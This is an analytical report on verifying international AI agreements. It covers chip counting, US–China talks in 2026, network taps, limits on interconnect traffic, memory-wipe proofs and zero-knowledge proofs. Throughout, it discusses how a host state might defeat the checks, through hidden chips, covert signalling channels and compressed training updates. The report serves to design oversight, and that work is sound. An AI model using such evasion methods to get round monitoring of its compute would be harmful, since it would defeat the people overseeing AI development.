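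The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, is more favourable to verification. It lists some forms of verification support among the lower-risk uses that governments should try first. It recommends testing each system for false alarms, deliberate manipulation and loss of accuracy over time, and testing the people and the software together. It also recommends a fresh review before anyone gives a support tool a more sensitive job. That review would matter in a treaty because software that sorts satellite pictures for analysts could gradually replace their judgement if budgets shrink and nobody looks at the pictures it sets aside.

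Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful. They say international weapons verification would need computers that every participant trusts to make sensitive measurements, which they call an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge. Their doubt is fair for a neural network that handles warhead data, but it seems too pessimistic for simpler devices, such as MIT's analog counter, which both sides can inspect part by part.

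Keeping a person in charge does not help if the person approves whatever the machine suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior US arms control official, cites reports that operators of military targeting software did this under pressure. With one American system, an operator could reportedly approve 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Ford does not discuss treaty verification, but an inspector who sees only a red light has even less to judge by than those operators. Su and colleagues similarly say that promises of human control may mean little without precise definitions and someone to hold accountable.

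The final judgement is better left to people because an accusation of cheating can end a treaty, and a government has to answer for that. A government can also consider things the network never measured, such as whether a damaged seal has an innocent explanation. People are not necessarily better than the network at spotting fakes. In the American test of 1967, inspectors accepted 38% of the fakes even with X-ray plates.

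A treaty could require inspectors to remeasure any item the software rejects, using a different instrument, while the item stays under joint guard. Inspectors and hosts would both sign the readings. A joint commission would hear the host's explanation and could order further checks. The inspecting government would decide whether the host had broken the treaty only after that, and neither the host nor the software would have a veto.

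This arrangement would also make it harder for a guilty host to blame the AI. Ford expects rivals to corrupt each other's training data and spread doubts about each other's AI tools. A host caught with a hoax could claim that someone had poisoned the network, and outsiders might easily believe it. But the host would have a much harder time explaining away a neutron count that its own staff had signed.

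## Counting AI chips under an international agreement

An agreement could also limit AI itself. Inspectors would then visit data centres, and the host would need to protect its AI models, training data and code rather than a warhead design. Many proposals start with compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, because it comes mainly from specialised chips that inspectors can count.

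### What an agreement might limit

The simplest rule would cap the number of advanced chips a country owns. Another would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that speed during training, 20,000 chips would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training, along with research they consider dangerous, until developers can build much more capable AI safely.

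An agreement could instead regulate what developers do with their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test each new leading model for how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely.

Inspectors can verify a cap on chip ownership by counting chips. To verify limits on training or use, they also need evidence of what the chips computed, which they might get by recording traffic between chips or repeating some of the computations. They still need the count because that evidence covers only the chips they know about.

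### Are chips like fissile material?

Researchers often compare AI chips with fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every nuclear warhead needs. A state without enough fissile material can't build a warhead. Large AI training runs depend on advanced chips in much the same way.

The comparison works best for manufacturing. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and they rely on equipment from a handful of companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the supply chain as narrow and suitable for monitoring. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, then 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

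Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so good records should account for every chip, whereas an enrichment plant's records never balance exactly.

Chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. This makes chips harder to control, because the parties would have to keep revising the list of chips that count. It is less clear whether rapid obsolescence helps a cheat. A hidden stock would fall behind newer chips, but it could remain valuable if the agreement restricts how everyone else uses those.

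More efficient algorithms could also make a hidden stock more useful. If they halve the computing needed for a given task each year, after three years 2,500 chips could do in 145 days what once took 20,000 chips the same time. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but much more slowly. As algorithms improve, a fixed cap on operations would allow more capable models every year, so the parties would have to keep lowering it.

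Civilian use is an even bigger difference. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Uranium for power stations also has a civilian use, but a state needs time and equipment to enrich it further before it can make a bomb. An operator can switch chips from permitted to forbidden work in minutes, without leaving a visible mark.

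Chips are also small, widely traded and not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite Singapore's February 2025 fraud charges against three men over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of tender documents, which found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services. These organisations could rent computing time on chips in another country without smuggling any, so a national cap would have to include rented chips as well as owned ones.

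### Checking that a declaration is correct

Suppose a host declares a million chips and lists the type, serial number and site of each. Inspectors have to check that the entries are correct and that the list is complete.

Inspectors can check a declared list of chips by sampling it. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one, and the chance is nearly the same for a list of a million chips as for one of 10,000. A matching label is not enough, because the host could put a genuine serial number on a broken or cheaper chip. Inspectors could also run a short test calculation on each chosen chip.

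The host could also move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Until the cameras are in place, inspectors would have to visit several sites at once.

A full list of sites might reveal military facilities. The host could instead publish a hash commitment for each entry, as UNIDIR's researchers proposed for missile silos, and reveal only the entries drawn at random. This would keep most of the list secret, but inspectors would still need access to any site drawn.

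Chips might also report their own locations. A server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key and returns. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is probably within 500 kilometres of the server. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore is in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least about 38 milliseconds. Several servers in different places can narrow the location further.

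This is a useful check against smuggling between distant countries, and the host may prefer it because it reveals only a rough location. It cannot distinguish two buildings in the same city. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main security problem is protecting the private key. If somebody extracts it, a cheap device in Singapore could respond in place of the chip in Shanghai. Existing chips would also have to be replaced or paired with a second processor.

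### Finding chips that nobody declared

Production records are the best place to start looking for missing chips. Suppose factory and import records show that the host received 1,040,000 chips, and it can prove it scrapped 20,000. It should have 1,020,000, but it declared 1,000,000. The missing 20,000 are only about 2% of the total, but they are enough for the 145-day training run in the earlier example. A gap that small could also come from poor bookkeeping, so the records have to be very accurate.

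Records should be easier to obtain for future chips than for those already sold through several dealers. The inspector also needs access to the host country's own factories, because Nvidia's sales records would not cover chips that China makes itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

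Inspectors could also search for undeclared data centres. An article in War on the Rocks notes that data centres and their power sources are visible from outside. Satellites can photograph construction, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and electricity records can show unusually heavy use. The article also notes that an agreement could require operators of known sites to produce usage logs.

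These methods work much better for one huge site than for many small ones. A host could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each using about 7 megawatts, and connect them to train one model. It could also hide 20,000 chips, which need 28 megawatts, beside an aluminium smelter that uses several hundred megawatts. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main methods.

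Staff might also report a violation. If 500 people know about a secret data centre and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. With 50 people, it falls to about 40%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government would choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talked. Whistleblowers would need a safe way to contact inspectors, and probably somewhere to live afterwards.

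### Six layers and the time they need

Baker and colleagues combine the main methods into six layers of verification. Their design covers operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so smaller users are exempt.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log what each chip does, for confidential analysis | One side may distrust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing | Basic versions exist, but a treaty needs much stronger ones |
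| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip | Substantial research |
| Analog sensors | Check whether power use and similar readings fit the declared work | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust | Substantial research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Relatively little |
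| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie well | Relatively little |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence with spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Relatively little |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that the six layers are largely independent. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But a secret site with a small, loyal staff could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and taps and sensors at declared data centres would record nothing about that site. For undeclared chips, the number of independent layers is probably smaller than six.

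Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in. Their rough estimate for one design of a secure processor attached to existing chips is that it could probably be ready in less than two years. The processor might compare a chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips it connects to, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Baker and colleagues include such devices in their network-tap layer.

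Another tool would limit how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it could not exchange as much data with other groups as training a large model normally requires. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, although training methods that need less communication would weaken it. They expect most of the other tools to take years.

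According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. An agreement reached soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors, staff and intelligence. This would be more intrusive than the researchers would like, because an inspector inside a data centre may learn things that a well-designed device would hide.

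Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. A feature that reports a chip's activity might also let someone shut the chip down remotely, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### What older treaties suggest

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days studying old treaties for lessons about AI, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. One team's paper, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combined the number of verification methods, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections happened automatically, the use of national technical means such as satellites, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks covered.

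| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. Washington and Moscow accepted demanding inspections because both had similar reasons and a similar ability to insist on them.

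The scores are useful for comparing treaty texts, but small differences mean little because the team chose the weights. It gave the most weight to the number of methods and the depth of access. The scores also don't measure whether inspections took place or caught anyone cheating. New START, for example, ranks second even though its inspections stopped almost six years before it expired.

Wan and colleagues find that verification works best when it prioritises access and triggers. For AI, however, they expect reporting duties and automatic triggers to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data. The AI agreement they consider most likely would therefore lack the access they recommend.

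Andersson Sundén and colleagues, another team at the event, studied 99 verification methods in 33 treaties. In two-country treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an institution about 47% of the time. Institutions used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did.

The team therefore proposes a new international organisation for AI. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. It would send inspectors to the largest sites routinely, and also when it detected an anomaly or a member requested an inspection. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

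Triggering inspections automatically would remove that political obstacle but also produce false alarms. If software checks 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flags 0.1% of them each time, it will cause about 52 unnecessary inspections a year. The parties would probably want an analyst to examine each alarm first, but a government could then pressure the analyst.

The organisation would also have trouble hiring staff and keeping its rules current. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. If the United States and China made the first agreement on their own, then judging by history they would inspect each other, and a permanent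 organisation might come later.

War on the Rocks draws another lesson from the 1963 nuclear test ban. Negotiators could not agree on a complete ban, so they left out underground tests, which required the most intrusive inspections. An AI agreement might similarly cover large declared data centres and leave out smaller ones. This would be easier to verify, but prohibited work could move to sites the agreement didn't cover, as nuclear testing moved underground.

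Governments also need a reason to join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the nuclear and chemical weapons organisations help members with peaceful technology, and suggests sharing safe AI applications in the same way. Dodge and Hochberg see the nuclear precedent as a warning. They say that some of the technology shared and people trained under Atoms for Peace, the American programme behind the IAEA, ended up in weapons programmes.

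### The case for starting small, and the case against any treaty

On 24 November 2026, 12 Chinese and Western researchers published a more cautious plan, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They want to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that can be checked, using oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. As first steps, they favour dialogue, research on verification tools that both countries can trust, and testing with officials and industry. They present these steps as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may need more ambitious arrangements.

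This order seems sensible because neither side would trust equipment the other had developed alone. The parties to the Trilateral Initiative reached the same conclusion about equipment for measuring plutonium. A trial count at one ordinary commercial data centre in each country could begin without new technology and would expose few secrets. It would show whether serial numbers match the records in practice, but not whether inspectors could find a hidden site.

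Dodge and Hochberg object to the whole project. They argue that American courts would enforce an AI treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would ignore it, and that China, which is behind, would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also think inspection is impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, without any change in inventory for an inspector to see. (A note says that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section with most of the verification argument, which the two then edited.)

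The point about inventory is a strong objection to rules on how chips are used, but a much weaker one to a cap on the number of chips. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspections and ceilings cannot control computing time, yet they recommend strict export controls on hardware and cloud access. Those controls amount to a ceiling on China's computing, enforced by the United States and its allies. Export controls also depend on knowing where chips go, so the smuggling cases they cite against a treaty also count against their own policy.

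Dodge and Hochberg's historical evidence is mixed. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and did nothing, which was a failure of enforcement more than of verification. Dodge and Hochberg also describe Soviet and Russian compliance with arms control as extremely poor, but Baker's 2023 review found no known major failure in the verification of the INF and START treaties. Those treaties covered large missiles, though, so their record doesn't show that inspectors could find 20,000 chips.

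Another disagreement is whether the United States can manage the risks without China. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs, such as chipmaking tools, could last five to ten years. Scher and Thiergart accept that an international agreement may be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security preserve America's lead. But export controls do nothing to reassure China about American AI, and if China catches up within ten years, Washington may want verification tools that take years to develop. Funding research on those tools now would not commit the United States to a treaty.

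### Where US–China talks stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had a dialogue on AI and an agreement to set up an incident channel, but they had not agreed to any limits on chips or training, or to any inspections.

The United States and China had made a narrower agreement on AI in nuclear command and control in November 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommended building on that agreement. The new dialogue came out of the Beijing summit of May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States initially issued no matching statement.

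Officials held the first session within trade talks in New York that September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the American side kept export controls on chips out of the talks. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue.

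Both governments confirmed the channel after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month and scheduled the next exchange for November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But a week later, they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

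An alert channel relies on each country to report its own accidents, so it does not verify anything. It could still be useful, like the launch notices that the United States and Russia kept exchanging after New START's inspections stopped.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but he described no way to check this. Trump said that at least minimal guardrails on AI would be positive, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026)). That week the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

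## Checking what a data centre computes

Inspectors need more than a chip count to tell what the chips are doing, and some of the evidence they need is data the host wants to keep secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It proposes simple monitoring hardware inside data centres, plus a separate centre, checked by both sides, that can analyse private data without revealing it.

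In June 2026, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out a more specific design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The design is meant for rivals such as the United States and China. The host's data stay inside the host's data centre and the inspector receives only a verdict, so it is an information barrier for computation. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system.

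The design is meant to check compliance with rules such as "run only approved models" or "do not help unapproved users with biological weapons". Cankaya argues that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, provide too little evidence of compliance. Inspectors would need evidence about individual computations. The hardest violation to catch would be the use of an approved model for forbidden work, since nothing about the model itself would look wrong.

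### From tap to verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The system would handle it like this:

1. The question enters a group of chips through a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap copies all the traffic on the cable without working out which parts belong to which customer.
2. The tap turns each block of traffic into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and sends only the hashes out.
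3. The host and the inspector both store the hashes and note when they arrived. The host also keeps the traffic itself, and a list of what it says each block contains.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed facility inside its own data centre.
5. Computers in the facility check the traffic against the hashes and the host's list. They then run the declared model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer.
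6. Software checks whether the work broke any rules.
7. The computers compare their verdicts and release only what the two sides have agreed to disclose.

The hashes act as commitments. Changing one letter of an answer changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different record with the same hash. So once the tap has sent the hashes, the host can't rewrite its records to suit the inspector's questions.

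But a hash can confirm only what data crossed the cable, not how it was produced, so the facility repeats the computation. A host could still run a secret calculation on its chips, but it would have to get the result out, and every outgoing block is supposed to match a declared calculation.

A check can fail in three ways. If the host can't produce a record that matches a hash, it fails the inspection. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or something may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. If the computers produce different verdicts, nothing leaves the facility and the discrepancy triggers an investigation.

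Even a disagreement can leak a secret. For example, an inspector's computer could be rigged to disagree whenever the model has more than a trillion parameters, which would reveal to the inspector that the model is that large. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before treating them as suspicious.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Warhead inspectors have struggled for decades to find electronics that both sides can trust. Cankaya thinks people working on AI verification should stop looking for them. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace elements in its silicon, and that this change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

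Unlike warheads, data can be copied, which is a big advantage for verification because each side can run the same check on its own computer. The only parts both sides have to inspect are simple ones that direct the light carrying the data.

The main one is an optical splitter. In its simplest form, it is glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of two. It has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. When the inspector's tap sends out hashes, a splitter gives the host an identical copy. The host compares this copy with hashes calculated from its own record of the traffic, so it will notice if the tap has sent anything else.

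A rigged tap might instead hide a message in the timing or colour of the light. To remove it, the host's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again as new light, at times that reveal nothing. The host could change the hashes during this conversion, so another splitter sends a copy back to the tap for comparison.

The sealed facility would contain at least three separate sets of computers, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The sets would come from different suppliers to make a shared flaw less likely. Splitters would send the same data to every set, and a verdict would leave the facility only if all the sets agreed. The inspector's set would therefore block a false verdict, and the host's would block any output that revealed a secret.

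Repeating an AI calculation takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for even one side to secure fully. Cankaya proposes pairing each powerful chip with a much simpler computer. The simple computer sends the chip the question but not the recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't just repeat the answer the host wants. The simple computer then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

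The sender of a network packet can freely choose some of the numbers in its header, which provides another place to hide data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would overwrite those numbers with random ones that both sides generate together, using the same commit-and-reveal procedure that could supply random numbers for training a warhead classifier. This would not remove messages hidden in the wording of users' questions. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

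All this depends on guards, cameras and inspections, because a splitter misses any traffic the host sends through a second cable around it. The host might also send signals by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya wants to keep such hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second, which is much easier than eliminating them.

At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text a second, which is plenty for secretly answering short questions. The limit is therefore much better at stopping a host from extracting a secretly trained model than from secretly using one. The sealed facility needs far stricter protection because the inspector's computers handle the host's secrets there, and leaking even a few bits could matter.

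### How many samples are enough

The facility cannot repeat everything. Suppose a fraction *f* of the records comes from illicit work, and the check always recognises an illicit record. One random sample is clean with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* samples are all clean is:

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are illicit, the chance that 300 samples are all clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An inspector who sees 300 clean samples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the illicit share is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples.

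| Clean samples | Illicit share is below (95% confidence) | Chance of catching an illicit share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Over 99.99% |

As with the chip counts, the total number of records hardly affects the sample size needed, but a limit of 1% is still a lot of work in a huge data centre. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 1% would be 170 million requests, or the work of 2,000 chips. With 10,000 clean samples, the limit falls to the work of about 60 chips.

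An inspector who takes 300 samples a day has 9,000 after a month, and a host whose illicit share stays at 0.1% then has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of escaping detection. But a single forbidden request among 17 billion would almost certainly be missed, however serious it was. Sampling is therefore much better suited to detecting violations that need a lot of computing, such as training a model, than rare misuse.

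The rule assumes the inspector's choices are random and the host can't predict them. The host has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspector will check. The chance of detection also depends on how the inspector samples. Suppose 0.1% of a host's records account for a fifth of its computing. If the inspector picks 300 records with equal probability, there is only a 26% chance of finding one of them. If each record's chance of being picked is proportional to the computing it accounts for, the inspector would almost certainly find one.

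The records also have to be complete, because clean samples give no evidence about traffic that bypasses the taps. And the check has to recognise every illicit record it examines. If it recognises only half, 300 clean samples put the illicit share below about 2%, not 1%.

### Getting the same answer twice

As with a jointly trained warhead network, the repeated calculation matches the original exactly only if the chips add numbers in the same order. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely words the model picks. If the facility tolerated such differences, a host could use them to hide information. With a free choice between two words at 100 places in an answer, it could hide 100 bits.

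Cankaya says the host can avoid this by recording the type of chip, the exact model, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model is in use. The facility can then repeat the additions in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a small language model, Qwen3 4B, though the software is still slow.

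Training is harder to check by exact repetition. A reader of the LessWrong forum's version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* objected that one unpredictable software component would prevent exact repetition, and that updating any component could too. The reader expected the cost to push work onto unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that predictable results are already the norm when a model is in use. The reader accepted this for models in use but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it.

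Small-scale measurements suggest that the objection is too strong for simple training runs but may hold for complicated ones. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that forcing exact repetition slowed the training of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. One part of the calculation slowed by 23% to 82%, and the slowdown grew with the length of the text. In a common arrangement that splits each layer of a model across several chips, the available settings for exact repetition cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes new software to fix this.

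### What the taps would cost

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data centre would cost about 0.01% as much as the data centre. The cost is low because text takes up little space. A group of 256 chips might produce 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Each token is sent in a package of about 250 bytes, so the group's output is around 96 megabytes a second, which an ordinary network card could handle.

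A data centre with 200,000 chips has nearly 800 such groups. Cankaya allowed for 100 times as much traffic as the answers alone would produce. Handling it would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. By comparison, xAI's Colossus 1 cost about $9.3 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI.

This estimate covers only materials, not the engineering, the guards or the sealed facility. Nobody has published how much other traffic a large AI data centre sends. Even if the hardware cost ten times as much, it would be only 0.1% of the total.

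Taps on the cables inside a data centre would cost more, because chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to storage would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost, and tapping the links between chips 0.2% to 1.5%. Even at that cost, the taps would only sample the traffic between chips. Many of the shortest links are copper, and a splitter can't copy their signals. Some of Google's groups of connected chips contain more than 9,000 chips, so a large training run could finish inside one group without its traffic crossing a tap on the links between groups.

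Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The Frankfurt exchange installed 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic for regulators. This is good evidence that the hardware can keep up with the traffic, but weaker evidence that it is secure, since an exchange does not expect a foreign government to attack the devices.

### Limiting the links between chips

An agreement that only bans new training could use Scher and Thiergart's limit on the data passing between groups of chips, instead of reading any traffic. During training, many copies of a model work on different data and constantly exchange corrections to their weights, but copies answering customers' questions don't need to communicate with one another.

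In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) calculate how large the difference should be for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. One set of corrections, at two bytes per parameter, is about 1.3 terabytes. If the copies exchange a set every ten seconds or so, each group of chips has to handle at least 100 gigabytes a second. Answering questions takes about one megabyte a second, roughly 100,000 times less.

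They then tested the idea on two connected machines with two A100 chips each:

| Work | Traffic between the machines, in megabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Training that exchanges corrections every 500 steps | Bursts of about 150 to 200 |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 |
| Answering in text | About 0.01 |

A limit of one megabyte per second separated the two kinds of work. Generating video also stayed below the limit, because each video took so long to compute. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded it, so an agreement would need an exception for loading. Generating images came fairly close to the limit with one request every two seconds, and a busier service might well exceed it.

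The training that exchanged corrections every 500 steps simulated a host's attempt to cheat. It used DiLoCo, a method designed for slow connections, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts of traffic were still easy to detect.

A more determined host could do better by compressing the corrections more effectively. The model in that test had eight billion parameters, so a set of corrections at two bytes per parameter is 16 gigabytes and would take about four and a half hours to send at one megabyte per second. If the host could compress it a hundredfold without ruining the training, sending it would take less than three minutes. The safety margin therefore depends on how far compression methods improve, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried only a basic one.

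They also point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and learns from the results, involves a lot of ordinary use and relatively little exchange of corrections. Their limit might not stop this kind of training, and it would not stop a host from training a smaller model inside one group of chips.

The prototype ran on the host's machines and used the host's software, so the host could easily falsify its readings. It also checked the traffic only every 15 seconds, so one of its alarms could miss short bursts, although a second alarm counted the total over an hour. A physical limit on the cable would be much harder to evade.

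Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes restricting memory and storage as well. Each group would have just enough of each resource to run a model of an agreed maximum size reasonably efficiently. This would leave less capacity for training inside a group, but the parties would have to agree on that size and keep revising it.

### Wiping the memory

A host might also train slowly and keep its progress in memory between inspections. If inspectors could make it wipe everything and reload only approved models, it would lose that progress.

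The difficulty is proving that the wipe happened. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of a method called proof of secure erasure. The inspector sends a short starting number, and the host's machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its whole memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each reply. If the machine had kept something else in one of those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing number, and its reply would come too late.

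The sampling rule applies here too, so 300 random questions would probably expose a host that kept 1% of its memory for secret data.

In the tests, the main processor could calculate about 40,900 numbers within the one-millisecond time limit. Amodo Design arranged the calculation so that recovering a missing number would require calculating at least 65,536 numbers. That is only about 1.6 times as many, so a host with a secretly faster processor might recover the number in time. The inspector could shorten the time limit, since memory normally responds in about 100 nanoseconds.

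On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory. After tests on a server with H200 chips, Amodo Design estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting the disks. This figure corrects the first published analysis, which left out part of the security requirement.

Disks are the main obstacle. A one-terabyte disk that could supposedly write 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160 and took more than an hour and a half to fill. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours. An agreement could keep disks out of the monitored groups, or the host could write to several disks at once, an approach Amodo Design plans to study.

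A wipe also has to cover every device at the same time, or the host can move its secret data from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and the operating system and drivers have to be left unwiped. Amodo Design thinks the unwiped part could be less than a gigabyte. That is too small to hold a large model, but it could hold compressed corrections from a training run.

### Proofs in place of a sealed facility

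Zero-knowledge proofs could let an inspector check a computation without giving the inspector's computers access to the host's data. The host would run a model, fixed in advance by a hash, and produce a mathematical proof that this model gave a particular answer. The inspector could check the proof anywhere without learning the model's weights.

The proof is slow to produce. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The same chip could do the calculation without the proof in about a second.

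Checking only a sample of requests reduces the computing power needed. By Cankaya's calculation, 100 of the 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the inspector could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the total, if the computation needed per proof keeps growing with model size as it has for small models.

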